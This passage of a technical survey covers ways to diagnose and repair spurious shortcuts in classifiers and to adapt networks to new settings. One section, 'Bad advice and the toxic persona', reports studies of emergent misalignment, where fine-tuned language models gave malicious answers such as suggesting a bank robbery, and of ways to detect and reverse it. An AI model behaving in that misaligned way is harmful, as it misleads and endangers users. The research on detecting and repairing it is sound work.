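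Recent scores are much lower than SHIFT's 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 features. Ablating 10 features scored 0.174, and ablating 500 scored 0.351, about a third of the possible improvement. These scores are not directly comparable with SHIFT's because the model and some of the tasks differ. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports better SCR scores from a method that makes the direction an autoencoder uses to detect a feature match the one it uses to reconstruct it. The method improved scores at every setting on the small Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and better when more were active.

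Such improvements are hard to evaluate because Chanin, who had helped develop SAEBench, also found that SCR is a poor measure of quality. He ran the test on the same autoencoder with five random seeds to see how much the score varied by chance. He then trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, to check whether those that learned the features best also scored best.

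| Features ablated | Smallest reliable difference between two scores | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| 500 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

With 500 features ablated, better autoencoders tended to score worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR). Even with 10 ablated, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the score with 500 features ablated fell during training, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends against using SCR at all. An engineer choosing an autoencoder for a repair would do better to try the repair on the actual task and measure accuracy in each group.

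### Trained dictionaries against random ones

SHIFT depends on a person recognising what a feature means, so it matters whether a sensible-looking feature is a real part of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the usual evidence for this by comparing ordinary autoencoders with deliberately weakened ones. One had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. Another used a random rule for when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at least 0.8.

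The handicapped autoencoders did almost as well as the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how well a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a city or person without disturbing others.

The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because in the fact-editing test, the version that matched ordinary training had directions that could move. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component 60% as long as the whole vector, which leaves plenty of room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues did not run SCR, and they describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. For someone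 using SHIFT, a convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence, and the engineer still has to ablate the feature and compare the result with a random control.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. This limits repairs, because an engineer can't ablate a spurious feature that the autoencoder never learned.

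In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) offer a partial solution. They used five biographies from Bias in Bios to retrieve similar text from a large general collection, then trained the autoencoders further on that text. They also tried a deliberately bad case, keeping only an eighth of each autoencoder's features. None of the results below includes retraining the probe.

| Autoencoders | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
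|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Full size, further training | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| One eighth of the features | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| One eighth, further training | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

The improvement for the full-size autoencoders is probably smaller than it looks. By the arithmetic used above, the worst group in the second row scored at most 86.8%. Muhamed and colleagues also chose which features to ablate using gender labels from balanced data, so the experiment doesn't show what a person could achieve without such labels. The improvement for the reduced autoencoders is much larger and suggests that further training helps most when important features are missing.

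### When to remove a feature

Removing a feature makes the most sense when an engineer cannot get examples in which the shortcut fails to predict the right answer. If such examples are available, training on them is usually better. On Bias in Bios, the classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT before retraining.

The engineer must also be able to name the feature and be sure that the model should never use it, as with a dog's collar. But deleting the feature for a purse's buckle would discard useful evidence.

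Finally, the unwanted feature's direction must be distinct from the directions of features the model needs. Before projecting it out, an engineer can estimate how much of a wanted feature would be lost by computing *v·w*, the dot product of the unwanted and wanted directions. If the two directions nearly coincide, the projection will also remove much of the wanted feature.

### Signs that the removal failed

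After the repair, the engineer should train a new probe to detect the removed feature in the activations that the classifier reads. Projection guarantees only that the activation has no component along *v*. If water backgrounds also change the activation along a second direction, such as one that tracks the colour blue, the new probe can still detect them. Even if the classifier ignores this remaining information, later retraining may bring the shortcut back.

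A more direct check is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender. With the reduced autoencoders of Muhamed and colleagues, the answers still matched 68.2% of the time after ablation, and retraining the probe raised this to 68.8%. The ablation had left enough gender information for the probe to rely on again. SHIFT with full-size autoencoders lowered the figure to 54.0%, and retraining lowered it further.

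The other warning sign is a loss of accuracy in the groups that the shortcut used to help. This happened to waterbirds on water when researchers switched off the location heads in the largest CLIP model. Some loss is normal, so the best comparison is with a model trained without the shortcut. If SHIFT had lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses to 80%, well below the 92.4% of the classifier trained on balanced data, there would have been reason to think that the researchers had also deleted features of the professions.

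Checking each group requires labelled examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and these may be scarce if the engineer chose removal because data was lacking. But testing needs far fewer examples than training. With 50 biographies of male nurses, an engineer could measure an accuracy of about 85% to within roughly 10 points, enough to distinguish a working repair from the original classifier's 24%.

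## Retraining with what the diagnosis revealed

Deleting a spurious feature works only if the model has better features to rely on. Marks and colleagues' biography classifier still had features for the professions after the researchers deleted those for gender. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) explain that removal can fail if the remaining features carry part of the same signal, or if the model relied so heavily on the shortcut that it never learned to use the right features.

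Their experiments with concept bottleneck models show both problems. In such a model, the score of a class *y* is usually a weighted sum of the concept scores *c<sub>k</sub>(x)* for the image *x*:

$$\text{score}_y(x) = b_y + \sum_k w_{yk}\,c_k(x)$$

Each concept comes with a description or example images, so a person can judge whether the model should use it and, if not, remove it by setting its weights to zero. A person can also correct a wrong concept score on a single image, but the shortcut will cause the same error on the next image.

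Enouen and Galhotra used two models of this type. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts from image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score about 10 to 30 short phrases as concepts. Six computer science students marked the concepts that seemed spurious. On Waterbirds, removing these concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%, but lowered Post-hoc CBM's from 25.8% to 13.9%. The researchers suspect that Post-hoc CBM, with so few concepts, had relied on the backgrounds and made little use of the birds.

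Retraining Post-hoc CBM on the same biased images raised its worst-group accuracy to only 33.2%. The original model's top concepts had included "sea", "lake" and "forest". After removal and ordinary retraining, the top concepts included "beach", "water" and "bamboo".

### From marked concepts to weighted examples

CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the expert's marks to change the training data. It first scores every training image on the marked concepts, which gives a list of numbers *v<sub>i</sub>* for image *i*. It then makes a copy of the dataset with the class labels shuffled, so that the marked concepts no longer predict the class. A small classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs of label and scores from real ones. If η(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>i</sub>*) is its estimated probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

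$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}$$

Pairs that would be more common without the spurious correlation therefore count for more in training.

Suppose the marked concepts identified the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. Shuffling the labels would put about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the real data.

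| Image | Real count | Expected count after shuffling | η | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (common) | 1,057 | 288 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Waterbird on land (rare) | 56 | 825 | 0.94 | 14.7 |

With these weights, land backgrounds would account for 74% of the waterbirds' total weight, the same share as for landbirds, so the background would no longer help predict the bird.

Real concept scores are noisier. For one student, the average weights were 0.6 for waterbirds on water and 7.1 for waterbirds on land. Land backgrounds then accounted for roughly 39% of the waterbirds' weight, up from 5%, but still 88% of the landbirds' weight, so the background remained a clue to the type of bird, though a weaker one.

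Giving a few images very large weights can also make training unstable. CBDebug therefore alters some of the low-weight images, which fit the shortcut. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the marked concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of a marked concept at 25% strength. For example, it might blend faint bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on a lake and keep the photo's label the same.

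### Results for CBDebug

The table shows worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the animal correlates with an indoor or outdoor setting.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
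| Remove and retrain | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweight only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Alter images only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

The largest gain was 26 points, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. But the repaired model was still wrong on almost half of its worst group, and reweighting alone did slightly better. The result varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Students who examined the same Post-hoc CBM agreed on only about half of the concepts, compared with 98% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds.

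Comparing CBDebug with Learning from Failure indicates how much the expert adds. Learning from Failure uses no human input and estimates from the course of training which examples lack the shortcut. It brought PIP-Net to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. The students' marks therefore added about 4 points on Waterbirds and 1 point on MetaShift, and neither gain is large compared with the variation between sessions.

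Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, mark the concepts for Post-hoc CBM. CBDebug then reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, so a language model can replace the human expert when the concepts are ordinary words. On photographs of celebrities, where gender predicts hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, slightly better than guessing.

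### Changing the last layer, the loss, the activations or the data

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair image classifiers that have no concept bottleneck. Four of them need *group labels*, which record an example's class and whether it has the spurious feature.

**Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, using the same number of examples from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight. The balanced set can be small, but the rarest group limits its size. If the rarest of four groups has eight images, the balanced set has only 32.

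**Group DRO**, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in their Waterbirds paper, changes the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group *g* is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; E[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\mid \text{group } g]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and puts more emphasis on those with a high loss. Because a large network can memorise a small group, Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

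**RR-ClArC** also changes the loss, but uses a direction *v* that tracks the spurious feature in the activations *a* of a chosen layer. Researchers estimate *v* from images of a single class, because otherwise it would also pick up the difference between the classes. The method then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

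The term in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along *v*. Training pushes it towards zero, so the network becomes less sensitive to the feature.

**P-ClArC** changes the activations. It projects out *v*, as in the previous section, and then adds back the average amount found in images without the feature, so later layers process every image as if it lacked the feature. Delzer and Bender also retrained those later layers. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, or the network could learn to represent the feature along a different direction.

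**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** changes the training data and needs no group labels. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. Suppose a classifier detects smiles partly from a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. The generator may change the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" just by making the watermark bolder. The teacher can see that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling".

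CFKD thus creates examples of the groups on which the shortcut fails, even if the original data contain none. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that a human teacher improved a simple classifier, whereas a teacher who answered at random reduced it to guessing. The benefit therefore comes from the teacher's judgments, not just from having more images. The benefit also depends heavily on the generator. On tissue images, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but three older generators produced no improvement.

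### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender tested the five methods on five datasets, each with one spurious feature.

| Dataset | What the classifier must decide | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
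| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow | Size of the follicle |

They deliberately made the first four datasets small and biased, with 800 training images and 200 validation images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the spurious feature and 98% of the other lacked it. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class lacked the feature and the other class was evenly divided. In both versions, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

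Before any repair, the network for symmetric Squares was right on 97.5% of validation images but only 51.1% of a balanced test set. The next table shows test accuracy averaged over the four groups. Methods that needed group labels were given the true ones.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
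| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
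| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The three methods based on interpretability (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two, and CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. In worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first on only four datasets and RR-ClArC on three.

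Most of CFKD's advantage comes from Squares and the celebrity photographs. On the three medical datasets, the means are close, ranging from 75.9% for DFR to 79.3% for CFKD. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why, because they lacked the pathology expertise to tell whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

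The set-up also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, which included minority examples unavailable to the other methods. A human expert could fill that role in practice, but would have to judge thousands of images. DFR works best on data that the network has not yet seen, and none was available. In most cases, the network classified all 32 of the balanced images correctly, which left almost no errors to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

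Bender co-created CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. CFKD's scores on Follicles and the four symmetric datasets are identical in the two papers, so the comparison does not independently confirm them. However, DFR's score on symmetric Camelyon17 was 71.9% in the earlier paper and 63.2% in the later one, although the unrepaired network scored 55.3% in both. A test by people with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

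### When the group labels come from SpRAy

An engineer usually has no group labels and must obtain them. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which clusters a model's heatmaps, and got usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The table shows average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% → 52.1% | 61.3% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
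| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% → 68.8% | 77.1% → 76.8% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% → 54.0% | 56.3% → 59.6% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% → 77.5% | 81.0% → 77.0% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% → 76.1% | 79.2% → 73.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels did worse than no repair (72.5%). The labels for Squares were nearly perfect, so the large changes there are due more to chance than to SpRAy. For the smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that actually had ten images, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there.

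For CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked up a black bar in a few images instead of the colour cast. Either feature might be another shortcut the network had learned by accident, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never succeeded, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and an engineer who didn't would probably do worse. That engineer might be better off labeling a few hundred images directly once a diagnosis has suggested what to look for.

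### Choosing a model with two validation examples

Every method has settings to choose, such as the layer at which to project or the strength of a penalty. An engineer normally tries several and keeps the version that scores best on validation data. A minority group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those images lowers the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points, as much as misclassifying 49 of the 98 images in a majority group of the symmetric datasets.

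A model that is right on half of a minority group has a 25% chance of getting the group's two validation images right. If an engineer tried ten such models and their errors were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got both right. Real candidates make related errors, so the exact figure will differ, but trying more models still raises the chance that one looks perfect by luck.

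In the comparison, validation scores sometimes favored settings that were not the best on the test set. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC scored best in validation with the projection near the start of the network, but would have done best on the test set with the projection in the middle. On Follicles, Delzer and Bender chose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test set, although another way of estimating the same direction would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has the most settings and was affected most. With SpRAy's labels on Follicles, choosing its settings by validation score worked about as well as choosing them at random. DFR and Group DRO have few settings, so they were less exposed to this problem.

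CFKD avoids the problem by choosing the version whose altered images the teacher most often accepts as genuine changes of class. For the other methods, putting more of the scarce minority examples into validation would help but would leave fewer for training, so it makes sense to collect new ones first and to try only a few settings.

### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Fine-tuning can also give a language model a fault that extends far beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, when someone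 needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features. For each feature *i*, they compared its average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\text{before}}$$

They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that increased most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the features help cause the behaviour.

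The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a persona. Several other features responded to sarcasm. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Some of those characters would give bad car advice, so strengthening them helps the model fit the new data but also brings out the rest of their behaviour.

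To repair the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

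Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the diagnosis on four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, while training on bad data had produced at most 35%. In the three models for which they report averages, features picked by reading their descriptions caused misalignment in 2.2% to 4.6% of answers, compared with at most 0.2% for features picked at random from those that had changed most. But only a fifth of the features picked by description caused misalignment, so a sinister description was not enough to show that a feature was a cause.

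### Did the repair need the diagnosis?

The retraining did not use the SAE. An engineer who knew only that the trouble began after fine-tuning on bad code could have tried retraining on good code straight away, which would have taken less compute than training an SAE with 2.1 million features. The persona explanation does make sense of the result, since a few good examples, even on another subject, could plausibly correct a fault with one shared cause.

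The diagnosis was more useful as a warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. An engineer who monitored the feature could therefore have checked the data before the model misbehaved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could easily reproduce it.

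There is also a repair that does depend on the diagnosis. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified features that cause misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then penalised the model during fine-tuning whenever it strengthened them:

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tune}} + \lambda\, E\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *z<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of feature *k* and *z<sub>k</sub>*<sup>base</sup> is its value in the original model. A mirror-image term covers features that fine-tuning weakens. Like RR-ClArC, the method discourages the use of one part of the model and leaves the rest free to learn. Averaged over six subjects, it reduced misalignment by 93%, while performance on the fine-tuning task fell by 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that it balanced these effects better than several alternatives, including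 a general penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's.

With longer training, however, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it did not return during a second pass through the data when the researchers used a hard projection instead of a penalty. A penalty only discourages the use of particular features, so training can bring the misalignment back through others. A projection completely blocks the directions it covers, but the misalignment could still return through directions it doesn't cover.

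The simple repair may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined misaligned models after further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. They behaved well in standard tests, but could become misaligned again when the prompt resembled the original bad data. Engineers who use this repair should therefore also test the model in such contexts, for instance by asking general questions in the middle of a coding task. They can retrain the model without knowing which training data caused the fault, but they need to know this to design the tests.

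## Adapting the model to a new environment

An engineer adapting a model wants it to work in one new setting and may accept worse results elsewhere, while an engineer repairing a model wants it to work in every setting. These aims can require opposite changes, because a feature that misleads the model in one setting may be good evidence in another.

Suppose a camera photographs a bird on land, and the bird's shape alone gives a 60% chance that it is a waterbird (odds of 3 to 2). In the Waterbirds training data, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear on land. At a hypothetical nesting site, 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds do. If shape and background are independent within each kind of bird, we can account for the background by multiplying the odds from shape by the ratio of the waterbird percentage to the landbird percentage.

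| What the model assumes about land backgrounds | Odds from the background | Chance of a waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Waterbirds training data | 1 to 19 | 7% |
| They carry no information | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| As at the nesting site | 4 to 1 | 86% |

Making the original model ignore the background would correct its answer here, but it would also discard evidence that is useful at the nesting site. A model that uses this evidence will start to fail when the nesting season ends, so the engineer has to consider how long the new relation will last and where else the model will run. The setting also mattered for the pneumonia model, whose asthma term suited insurers but not hospitals.

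### Tuning one block of layers

The usual way to adapt a network is to fine-tune it on labelled examples from the new environment. With few examples, the network is likely to overfit, so engineers often tune only the last few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that tuning earlier layers sometimes works better.

They trained image classifiers on source data, then tuned one block of layers at a time on a small target set and froze the rest. Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. Tuning a middle block worked best for new subtypes of known classes, such as unfamiliar kinds of vegetable. Tuning the last layer worked best when the labels changed or when a spurious feature stopped predicting them. The table gives accuracy on new target images, and its last column gives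 the accuracy of an automatic rule explained below.

| Dataset | What changes | No adaptation | All layers tuned | Best block tuned | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | Subtypes | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | Subtypes | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
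| CIFAR-Flip | Every label swapped for another | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer predicts the bird | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | Gender no longer predicts hair colour | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

(The paper calls all of these averages, but the figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies. Even a model that relied entirely on the background would get half of a balanced test set right.)

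Most of the improvement comes from adapting the model at all. Choosing the best block to tune adds 8 points on CIFAR-Flip but less than one point on ImageNet-C and Living-17. On CIFAR-C, tuning the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over tuning the whole model shrank as the target set grew.

The pattern also held for two natural shifts. On tissue images from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, tuning only the earliest layer of a CLIP model gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers and 90.1% for tuning only the last. On satellite images from other regions and years, tuning the last three attention blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning all layers.

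### The two-layer case

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a network of two layers,

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

where the matrix *B* is the first layer, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and *v* is the last layer. Suppose a new camera distorts every input from *x* to *Ax*, and *A* is a matrix with an inverse. Replacing *B* with *BA*<sup>−1</sup> cancels the distortion exactly, since *BA*<sup>−1</sup>*Ax* = *Bx*. Changing *v* may not be enough. If *B* reads only the first of two input numbers and *A* swaps them, the information the model needs never reaches the last layer.

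Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct answer is multiplied by *t*. Replacing *v* with *tv* solves this. Changing *B* may not work. For example, if *t* is −1, the correct answers can be negative, but if all the numbers in *v* are positive, no choice of *B* can make the output negative.

Tuning both layers could make either correction, but it can still do worse than tuning one, because a small target set does not determine both layers. For example, suppose an invented network without φ computes *v*(*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>), with all three weights initially equal to 1. The correct answer in the target is *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>, but *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero in every target example. Tuning only the first layer raises *b*<sub>2</sub> to 3, which gives the correct answer. Tuning both layers in small steps raises *v* and *b*<sub>2</sub>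 together until each reaches √3, or about 1.73. The network then computes 1.73*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>, which fits every target example but has the wrong coefficient for *x*<sub>1</sub>, where the original network had the right one. Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can do worse than first-layer tuning in this way.

### Choosing the layers automatically

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block, plus labelled target examples to compare the results. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a rule that needs a single run. For each set of weights θ in the network, they compute the *relative gradient norm*,

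$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the target examples. A high value means that the examples call for a large change relative to the weights' present size. In each pass through the data, the rule rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result, so layers with a low value hardly change.

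The rule matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, with no improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA. It fell short of tuning the best block on six of the seven, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. An engineer with four blocks and a small target set can usually try tuning each one.

To test whether the best block to tune is the one at fault, the researchers added noise to the weights of one block of an undamaged network and then tuned different parts. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block gave 92.5%, tuning everything gave 87.8%, and tuning the last layer gave 33.7%. When the noise was anywhere else, tuning everything came within one percentage point of the best result. Freezing the later layers seems to matter most when the fault is near the input.

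### What later work confirms and revises

Models that control robots are a good test because their parts have distinct jobs. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They tuned one region at a time and measured how much its weights changed relative to their original size. Changes in lighting and colour mainly required changes to the vision encoder, while reworded instructions mainly required changes to the language part. Unfamiliar objects required changes to both the vision encoder and the part that produces movements. All five models showed this pattern.

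The researchers then tried to predict it before any training. Their diagnostic compares activations on ten unlabelled observations from the new setting with a stored sample from the source setting, and measures how sensitive the output is to each region's weights. It ranked the regions almost correctly, with a median rank correlation of 0.91. They used the scores to distribute LoRA adapters, which are small matrices trained while the original weights stay frozen. The table shows how often one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed simulated tasks when lighting, layout, objects and instructions all changed together.

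| Treatment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 23.4% |
| Adapters distributed at random | 42.8% |
| All adapters in the most affected region | 56.1% |
| Adapters spread evenly | 62.4% |
| Adapters distributed by diagnostic score | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6% |

The four adapter treatments trained about the same number of weights. Tuning only the most affected region, the surgical approach, did worse than spreading the same capacity evenly. This is an important limit on the 2022 result because a real move to a new site often changes several things at once.

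On a physical robot with reworded instructions, the diagnostic-guided adapters succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, full fine-tuning in 22, and evenly spread adapters of about the same total size in 7. Full fine-tuning did much worse than the diagnostic-guided adapters in scenes that neither had been trained on, with 2 to 11 successes compared with 11 to 23. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier might have helped. When something partly hid the target object, the diagnostic's scores were spread over many layers and its adapters had no advantage.

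For language models, choosing which layers to adapt seems to help most with keeping old abilities. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, and put adapters only in layers where it is low. This requires example questions from the target task but no answers. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.2-3B after training on mathematics.

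| Treatment | Mathematics | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Adapters in all layers | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Adapters in all layers, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| Adapters in selected layers | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Tuning only the selected layers taught the model slightly more of the new skill and preserved nearly all of the old one. But the layers were selected because they contribute most to the target task, not because of what changed between source and target, so the result supports tuning fewer layers more than it supports matching layers to a diagnosis.

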